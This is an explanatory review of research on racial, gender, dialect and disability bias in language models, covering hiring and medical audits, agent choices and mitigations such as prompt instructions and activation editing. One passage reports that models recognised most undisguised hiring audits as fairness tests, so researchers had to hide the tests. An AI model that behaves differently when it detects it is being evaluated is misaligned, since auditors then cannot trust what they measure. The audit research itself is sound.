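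Post-training did not seem to reduce prejudice against the dialect. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, but not its predecessor, GPT-3. GPT-3.5's adjectives for African Americans were much more favourable, with an average rating of 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.22 for GPT-3. The rating for the dialect only rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against it.

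Ten of the 12 model versions were older than ChatGPT, so tests of newer models matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, standard English got better ratings on almost every trait, though most effects were small to moderate. The effect for articulateness was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, while the effect for determination was negligible. Part of the effect may therefore be a judgement about formal writing rather than about the writer's character.

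When DeepSeek-V3 was given both versions side by side, the average effect grew by about half. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but additional Llama models did not do so consistently. The side-by-side results matter because a tool that ranks applicants has to compare them.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side ratings, this increased the bias of two of the three models. The researchers present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, without showing any dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled tweets that were still in the dialect. Post-training may suppress insults about a named group without changing how a model rates a piece of text.

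Newer models can also favour standard English when they aren't judging a speaker. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the probabilities six models gave to continuations in standard English and African American English. All six gave standard English a higher probability, even after a passage in African American English. This is unsurprising if most of their training text was in standard English. Results varied when the models had to choose between two written options. After a passage in the dialect, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

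### From association to treatment

To test whether models with stronger associations treat people less fairly, Bai and colleagues had models write short profiles of two people and then assign them to two roles, such as executive and secretary. The models tended to give the less desirable role to the person from the marginalised group, though the bias was weaker than in the word-association task. The models refused about 20% of these requests but none of the word-association ones.

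An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), measured the connection between GPT-4's association scores and its biased decisions. The odds of a biased decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 (the maximum bias) as at a score of 0 (no bias). If the odds were even at 0, the model would make a biased decision about 73% of the time at 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its list of stereotyped pairs may have influenced its decision.

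Abdullah X separated the two by using Chilean surnames. Earlier research on over four million residents of Santiago had shown that certain surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. Abdullah X used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones, including the rare ones to check that models were not simply reacting to unusual names. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each, or 8,256 in total.

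In the association test, a model divided 100 points among possible outcomes for a person with a given surname, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. In the decision test, it scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' records were identical except for the name. An effect on decisions counted as practically zero only if the data ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

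| Model | Extra high-status points for elite over common surnames | Effect on decisions (standard deviations) | Practically zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | Unclear |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | Unclear |
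| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | Unclear |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but it had no measurable effect on the model's decisions. Even when the prompt let models answer that a surname was not enough information, Gemini inferred high status from every elite surname, while four other models always declined.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. Nearly all the effects on decisions were also close to zero, which leaves little for the associations to predict. The individual results for Gemini and Claude are more convincing, and show that a model can have a strong association without acting on it, at least when it scores complete records one at a time. The study omitted its planned repeat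 runs because it had gone over its budget of a few dollars.

The finding fits older research on models much simpler than current chatbots. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the programs that used them, across hundreds of trained models. They found no reliable correlation that held across tasks and languages.

The results from GPT-4 and from Chile may both be right, because the decisions differed so much. Bai and colleagues made a model choose between two people whose profiles gave it little reason to prefer either. In the Chilean study, the model had relevant evidence about the candidates and never had to compare them. BBQ makes a similar distinction between questions with and without enough information. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, its decisions became less biased, though not perfectly fair.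 An association may therefore matter most when a model has to compare people and has little other information about them. Neither study varied both the amount of evidence and the need to compare, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Why names, labels and dialect give different answers

Even direct tests of how models treat people can disagree, because researchers signal a person's group in different ways, such as with a name, a dialect or a plain statement like "the user is a Black man". Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared these cues, along with excerpts from people's earlier conversations, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked for advice about health, salary or the law. The right answer never depended on race or gender.

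The cue used to signal a user's race affected a model's answers more than the race it signaled. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answer to each question. With the same cue, the changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98. With different cues for the same race, the correlation fell to 0.66. Dialect had the lowest correlation with the other cues, at 0.49.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue indicated that the model favoured Black users and another that it favoured white users, by margins too large to be chance. If we treat the majority of cues as correct, a study that used only one cue would have got the direction of racial bias wrong about a third of the time, though the majority may itself be wrong.

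One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to detect the signal of a user's race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts and counted how often the models correctly identified a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Name (depending on the list) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
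| Earlier conversations | Under 2% | Under 2% |

If a model treats "Tyrone" and "Greg" alike, it may be ignoring race, or it may not have linked either name with a race. Stating the person's race removes that doubt, but Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that an explicit mention of race can trigger safeguards added in post-training, and these may hide what the model would otherwise do.

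A cue also conveys more than group membership. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of María Quispe, a name that suggests both an ethnicity and a social class. Dialect changes the wording of the request itself. In the advice study, OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's, so it must have been responding to the language. Readability also mattered. With each additional school grade of reading difficulty, GPT-5.2 suggested a starting salary $254 lower on average.

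A model may process two names differently even when they look equivalent to a person. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined how 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, handle first names. Many keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" in two. Among 7,469 fairly common names, at least one tokenizer had a single token for 47.2% of those typical of white Americans but only 17.6% of those typical of Black Americans. Differences in the names' frequency and length did not fully explain the gap.

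The researchers then compared whole and split names from the same racial and gender group, matched for frequency and length. Inside the models, the two kinds of name differed in how strongly they activated words such as "excellent" in prompts about hiring, lending, fellowships and medical assessment. The difference may come from training frequency rather than splitting, because names with their own token may also have appeared more often in the training text. Either way, researchers who compare a whole white name with a split Black one could mistake some of this difference for a response to race.

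Many hiring audits vary only the applicant's name, and their findings may not hold for an applicant who reveals the same identity through dialect or by stating it. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting the result for each.

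## Do models treat people differently in hiring, medicine and everyday tasks?

Most researchers who have tested whether models treat people differently have found that they do, though the differences are usually small and not always in the expected direction. Some older models favoured White and male job applicants, while many newer models slightly favour women and Black applicants and penalise disabled applicants. In medicine, a patient's homelessness has changed models' advice more consistently than race has. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments, because outsiders can rarely examine the systems that employers and hospitals use.

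### How a correspondence audit works

Social scientists have used correspondence audits for at least fifty years to detect discrimination by people. They send out pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the applicant's name, and compare the replies. In a 2004 American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names.

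With a language model, researchers can repeat the exercise thousands of times at little cost. They give the model a job description and a résumé, ask whether to interview the applicant, and then change the name. The usual measure is the callback gap:

gap = share of White applicants called back − share of Black applicants called back

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, point out that this method typically understates unequal outcomes. A screening program that deleted every name and pronoun before scoring would pass the audit, but it could still reject women more often than equally capable men, for instance by marking down gaps in employment.

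### Early audits of language models

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes one of the best-known early studies. The researchers tested three models that produce embeddings of whole texts rather than writing answers as a chatbot does. They put 80 different names on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and treated the most similar 10% as selected. Testing the three models across nine occupations gave 27 tests.

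White names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's names in every test. These are percentages of tests, not applicants, so they do not show how large the gaps were.

Some of the effect may come from how common the names were. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black men's names. But Black women's names did better than Black men's names in two thirds of the tests, even though the two groups of names were about equally common.

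Gaebler and colleagues got very different results when they tested chatbot models. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns that signalled different races and genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated every version from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

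The Texas district is unusually diverse, which might have been a reason to prefer minority teachers there. But GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when the researchers replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and also when they told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules.

### Has the direction of bias reversed?

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same audit on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether that candidate should get a phone interview.

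Only pairs in which the two candidates got different answers affect the gap. The answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, was yes for only the White candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Patrick Kline and colleagues had found a gap of 1.6 points in an experiment with 108 large American employers.

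None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured White candidates. Seven clearly favoured Black candidates, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B. Two more leaned the same way, but so slightly that the result could have arisen by chance with so many models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues had gender results for twelve of these models, and ten favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku favoured them most, by 5.80 points.

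Positive numbers in this selection of results mean that the model favoured White or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that models at first reproduced the bias in their training text, that post-training then made them favour minority candidates, and that better methods are now bringing them back to neutral. This is plausible, but the evidence for the first step comes from a single model, GPT-3.5, which favoured women and minority applicants in the Texas study. The two teams may have used different versions, but the conflicting results suggest that the direction of bias depends on the job and the question as well as the age of the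 model.

### What post-training does to hiring decisions

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested the role of post-training by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The study covered 29 models, 20 of them instruction-tuned, and 177 occupations that account for nearly half of US employment.

For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidates with different education, experience and skills. They made eight versions of every résumé, each stating outright a different combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not. A model then made 70,800 choices, each between two résumés from different candidates.

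Because the two candidates also differed in qualifications, the researchers had to separate the influences. They fitted an equation of this form:

log [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = β × difference in group + δ × difference in qualifications + λ × difference in position

Gender, race and disability each have their own β. For women in the instruction-tuned models it was 0.119, and e to the power 0.119 is about 1.13, so the models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. This means a woman would be chosen over such a man about 53% of the time. Black candidates had an 8% advantage over White ones, and disabled candidates had a 6% penalty. The advantage for women was about as large as the advantage from an extra year of education.

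All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. The models differed more on disability, and some favoured disabled candidates.

Across ten matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, post-training increased the advantage for women from about 3% to 13%, the advantage for Black candidates from 2% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates from 3% to 8%. The relative increases, 396%, 413% and 152% respectively, look large because the starting points were so low.

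Post-training also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235–352%. Base models chose almost at random in this task, so they had little room to discriminate. Relative to education or experience, gender and race became only modestly more important, and disability became somewhat less important. "Amplifies" is therefore accurate for the outcomes candidates would experience, but it does not mean that post-training made the models give more weight to group membership at the expense of merit.

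Wang and colleagues then compared the models with human employers, using a review of 169 correspondence experiments from several countries.

| Comparison | Human employers | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 4% more positive responses for women | Women chosen 13% more often |
| Black and White candidates | 32% fewer for Black candidates | Black candidates chosen 9% more often |
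| Disabled and non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer for disabled candidates | Disabled candidates chosen 6% less often |

The 9% is an average across models, whereas the earlier 8% pools all their decisions. The comparison with people is rough because employers in the experiments typically inferred race from a name and decided whether to reply, while the models read an explicit statement of race and had to choose between two people. The human figure also varies a lot. Kline and colleagues' experiment with large American employers implies only about 9% fewer positive responses for Black applicants.

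To find out why disability fared differently, Wang and colleagues examined OLMo 3, whose training data is public. Of the 110,295 post-training examples about safety, 4.6% mentioned disability, 5.1% mentioned race and 5.8% mentioned gender. The gap was wider for conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

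The researchers also measured how far changing one label on a résumé, such as "disabled", moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. In the final layer, post-training raised this effect by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black candidates, but lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates.

These findings are consistent with each other, but they do not prove that the training data caused the difference. Wang and colleagues did not test this directly by retraining a model on more balanced examples. There is further reason for doubt because Gadhia and colleagues, who studied the same model family, found that the examples from the first stage of post-training did not explain why OLMo 3 wrote about women workers more often.

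### Prejudice, overcorrection or guesswork?

The idea that models simply inherited the prejudices in their training text fits the results for the embedding models and for GPT-3.5 in the audit by Gao and colleagues. It also fits the disability penalty, which was already present in base models. It does not fit the base models' slight preference for women and Black candidates, because models that inherited these prejudices should penalise every group that people have written about unfairly.

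Overcorrection explains the newer results better. Developers train models not to demean women or Black people, and this training may lead a model to favour them without being asked. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the effect "over-alignment" in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They wrote pairs of résumés for real job postings. In some pairs the candidates were equally qualified, and in others one clearly had more of the required skills. When nine models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they picked White men least often, though GPT-5 treated the groups almost alike.

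When one candidate was better qualified, the models Castleman and colleagues tested overrated weaker candidates from all groups at similar rates. The models' preference for some groups therefore seems to have worked mainly as a tie-breaker, which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that signs of group membership may be overriding qualifications. A tie-breaker matters in practice because a popular job attracts many nearly equally qualified applicants.

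*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the same models can favor non-White candidates when a job advertisement uses inclusive language and disfavor them when it uses phrases about cultural fit that can quietly signal exclusion. An employer could therefore reverse the bias by rewriting an advertisement.

Economists' third explanation for discrimination by people is statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot observe an applicant's ability may guess it from the average for the applicant's group. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. When a résumé had no work experience, post-training reduced the odds for candidates who were women, Black or disabled by 5–7%. When a résumé showed skills, the instruction-tuned models gave these candidates more credit for them than they gave others. The researchers leave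 open whether the models' implied beliefs about the groups are accurate. Even if they are, judging people by a group average is unfair to those who differ from it.

Another experiment shows more directly that models fill gaps with stored knowledge. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the names of 995 public figures to ordinary people described in short texts. When the text stated the person's job, three current models never replaced it with the public figure's. When the text mentioned no job, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the public figure's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name. In job applications that listed only hobbies, a famous name raised leadership ratings by 0.22 points out of ten in GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The study tested associations with individuals rather than groups, but the same tendency would give group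 associations more influence over how models rate applicants who say little about themselves.

### Why audits still disagree

Some current models show almost no bias when a name is the only clue to a person's group. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models gave ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

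In yes-or-no decisions, the average gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error ruled out a gap much above half a point. Black applicants received job ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but that could be chance. The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as race. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places in a ranking.

The models ranked candidates equal every time when they had identical records and different names. When the researchers later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a fairness test in 89% of cases. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test by placing the names among candidates of varying quality, and only 2% of the answers then mentioned fairness. Their main result for rankings comes from these disguised tests, so it does not depend on how the models behave when a test is obvious.

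The type of decision also matters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions more money on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The male and female versions also described the applicants differently, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers made the wording identical, a male name, title and pronouns still detectably raised the estimate in only some models, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. So a model that prefers to interview women could still suggest paying them less.

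There is no reliable ranking of models by bias. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit tools on ten leading models. The tools generally found bias, but their results differed on which models had the most.

### Medical advice

Unfair treatment is harder to identify in medicine than in hiring, because a patient's sex, ancestry or living conditions can be relevant to a diagnosis. Researchers usually keep the symptoms and test results the same and change only the description of the patient. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) did this with emergency cases. *Nature Medicine* published a larger version of the study in 2025.

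The published study collected over 1.7 million answers from nine models, using 1,000 cases with 32 descriptions of each patient. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They more often recommended advanced scans for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified them.

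The bias sometimes meant more care for disadvantaged patients, which can also harm them. An unnecessary procedure can injure someone, and a psychiatric assessment can distract from a physical illness. The size of the effects varied greatly. In the smaller 2024 version of the study, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for a homeless patient than for one whose background it did not know. Differences in how urgent the models judged a case to be were significant in only two of the nine models, and were about 3%.

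Doctors in the United States treat the pain of minority patients less than that of White patients, so pain treatment is a natural place to look for prejudice that models have inherited. Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* The models read up to 56 cases in which the patient was male or female and of one of four races. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others only implied them with a name.

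None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of the researchers' two experiments showed a reliable difference. On a pain scale from 0 to 10, they could rule out differences of more than one point, and of more than a quarter of a point for nearly all the clinician-written cases. They were much less certain about opioids. In the smaller experiment, they could not rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points in how often patients got a strong opioid.

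The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. Older models had done worse on race and sex. An earlier study found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently on the same clinician-written cases.

Randomness can also look like bias. Young and Matthews cite a test in which a clinical AI changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs on identical cases, and in 17.9% when the decision was about controlled drugs. If 10% of a model's answers change with the patient's sex and 10% change when the same case is rerun, the audit has not found any bias. In an earlier study of emergency cases, Young and Matthews found that between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions changed with the patient's gender, depending on the model. Randomness could explain the lower figures but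 is unlikely to explain the higher ones.

Other medical studies still find clear differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen estimated that women needed less pain medication than men. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used the kind of forced choice that Bai and colleagues developed, and reported a "bias rate" of 90% for GPT-4o on real case reports with altered labels. A forced choice tends to bring out weak preferences, so the 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten patients would get worse advice.

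It is more useful to test whether the changes would have harmed anyone. Young and Matthews describe an audit of emergency care that compared the models' decisions with what had happened to patients. Mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not. Together with Omar and colleagues' results on homelessness, this suggests that audits limited to race and gender may miss some of the most serious problems.

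Models can also misrepresent who gets a disease when they invent patient cases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97% of the cases it invented about sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The disease is more common among Black Americans, but students who learned from such cases might fail to recognise it in anyone else.

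### Everyday decisions

AI agents now book appointments, shop and send messages for people, and must guess what their users would want. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines these guesses for stereotypes, using scenarios based on a US government survey of how people spend their time, from childcare to fishing tournaments.

In each scenario, GPT-5.4 played 20 invented characters from every group and chose between two reasonable actions. The groups differed in race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers calculated the share of each group that chose a given action, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest shares. For example, 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, compared with 100% of those in every other political group, a gap of 75 percentage points.

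The researchers found 506 cases with a statistically significant gap, but this number does not show how common such bias is, because they were looking for gaps. They dropped scenarios that showed little difference in an early trial and had the model write new ones, up to three times. They also did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts, so some of the cases could be due to chance.

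Most of the stereotypes are probably not specific to one model. When Alexander and colleagues gave 306 of the scenarios to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in a similar order more than 90% of the time. But all three models used the same invented characters, whose backgrounds and preferences were written by a language model, so some of the stereotypes may come from those descriptions rather than from the decisions.

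Some patterns recurred across unrelated scenarios. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as a website or written form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy, for example by walking to a quieter restroom. In nearly half the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, which rarely happens with real people.

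Each of these choices is harmless alone, but the effects could add up. An agent that assumed a Native American user disliked paperwork might phone a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving the user with no record if something went wrong. This has not been observed in a real product. The models in the study played characters whose group was given, but a personal assistant would have to infer its user's group and would usually have much more information about the person.

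Human reviewers do not always recognise such stereotypes. The researchers asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved investigation. In one scenario, women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic.

### Biased advice and real cases

Employers and doctors often describe AI as an adviser and leave the final decision to a person. This protects applicants and patients only if the person notices bad advice. Wilson and Caliskan warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over conflicting evidence. In an experiment published in 2025, Kyra Wilson and others found that biased recommendations from a language model changed people's hiring decisions.

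There is less evidence than one might expect about how fair people's decisions are when an AI helps them. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) notes that researchers have typically asked people whether an AI seems fair, without measuring the fairness of the decisions they make with it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that, on a real recruitment platform, recruiters who searched for candidates themselves produced lists that were fairer to both genders than those from automatic matching, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. The study describes the software as AI-driven matching, which may not be a language model.

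In the most prominent court case, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not establish that anyone suffered discrimination. Gao and colleagues, who describe the ruling, do not say whether the software uses a language model.

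Other well-documented cases involve different technology. Amazon's abandoned recruiting program predated today's chatbots. A commercial program that identified patients for extra care, also not a language model, reproduced racial bias among millions of Americans because it used past spending on a patient as a measure of need. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator audited AI recruitment tools and made nearly 300 recommendations after finding problems with fairness and privacy, but its findings cover recruitment software in general. These cases show that biased software can affect people on a large scale, but they cannot show how often a language model has done so.

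## What reduces discrimination, and with what side effects?

Developers and employers can act against discrimination at every stage, from the training text to the final decision. Adding instructions to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it was unreliable in realistic hiring tests. Editing a model's internal state worked much better in the same tests, but it requires access to the parameters. Both methods aim to make a model treat otherwise identical applicants alike. This does not guarantee equal outcomes for different groups, and it may be the wrong aim for disabled applicants.

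### Changing the training examples

In the invented nurse example, where 90 of 100 sentences continue with "she", a developer could add a copy of every sentence with the gendered words swapped. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. The training text would then contain 100 of each pronoun, so the best-fitting probability for each would be one half.

In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues tried swapping male and female words in the training data of programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs had been much more accurate when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for an occupation. Swapping, together with a correction to the word embeddings, removed this gap on their test and barely affected accuracy on standard ones. These were small, specialised programs, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot trained on trillions of tokens.

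Swapping also creates false sentences, such as medical advice for pregnant men, and replacing "blind" with "sighted" in a sentence about a guide dog produces nonsense. A model trained on the balanced text might no longer reflect that most nurses are women, which matters to someone studying the nursing workforce. Race is harder to balance because most sentences that reveal it contain no single word to swap, and a dialect can affect a whole passage.

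Post-training needs far fewer examples than pretraining, and developers can write them to show fair treatment. It has made models' statements about Black people much more favourable, but it has also increased the influence of group membership on their hiring decisions. Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the penalty for disabled applicants most in occupations where disabled workers are most common. The advantage for women grew in better-paid occupations.

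Training against one kind of prejudice at a time can miss prejudice against people who belong to two groups. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five favoured women, and most penalised Black men. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.379 points more, White women 0.223 more and Black men 0.303 less.

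If the four race and gender groups are the same size, Black candidates average only about 0.07 points less than White ones, because the high scores of Black women offset the low scores of Black men. The differences are small, but they would reduce a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80. An and colleagues suspect that developers overcompensated for some biases and introduced others, but did not test this.

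### Telling the model to be fair

An employer who uses a commercial chatbot cannot retrain it but can tell it to ignore race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of principles. In simple hiring prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates close to zero.

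Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the description came from Meta. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity hardly changed the result, so the models were not just responding to a hint that the company wanted diverse staff.

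Asking the models to write out their reasoning before deciding removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find it fair, and then make it unfair by adding a sentence about how selective to be. Newer models may be less sensitive to such changes, since Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no racial gap in five of them.

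Other research confirms that asking models for reasons does not reliably reduce discrimination. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models compare applicants with and without first giving a short explanation. The average gap between the most and least favoured groups was 7.2 percentage points with the explanation and 6.5 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap narrowed in some models and widened in others.

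### Hiding names

Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether bias survives when an employer removes names from résumés. They wrote 100 résumés for real jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with the same qualifications but different languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The researchers associated these details with men or women from four ethnic groups.

The models identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.13 for ethnicity with none of the added details and 0.97 with languages as the only added detail. No single detail revealed gender as clearly. The model scored 0.47 for gender with languages alone, 0.77 once the researchers added activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

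Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. The researchers deliberately used strong stereotypes, such as volunteering at a mosque, so the signals in real résumés would often be weaker. Some details may also be relevant to a job. Membership of a robotics club, for example, suggests technical interest. But in a further test of four models, the résumé versions differed only in the languages listed, which no job required, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often.

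Universities can reveal race too. When Karvonen and Marks added a mention of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured applicants from two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Employers could also remove universities and languages, but they would lose information that matters for many jobs. Hiding identity also makes bias harder to measure, because employers who don't know applicants' race can't compare rejection rates by race.

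### Editing the model's internal state

As a model reads a résumé, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, the model's internal state. As with word embeddings, a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space these numbers define. Karvonen and Marks found the direction for race by taking the difference between the average state for texts about Black people and the average state for texts about White people. They found the direction for gender in the same way.

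While the model reads a new résumé, the method moves its state to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original state, u is the direction, of length 1, v · u is how far the state lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. In an invented example, the average position is 6 for White applicants and 2 for Black applicants, so b is 4. If an applicant's state is at 5.5, the method subtracts 1.5 along u, bringing it to 4, and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. It repeats this for every token in every layer.

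In four open-weight models, editing reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also reduced the bias based on universities, even though the researchers had found the directions using unrelated invented texts that signalled race and gender in other ways. This suggests the directions capture something more general than a response to particular names.

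The main side effect was a loss of general ability, which Karvonen and Marks measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | Score before editing | Score after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

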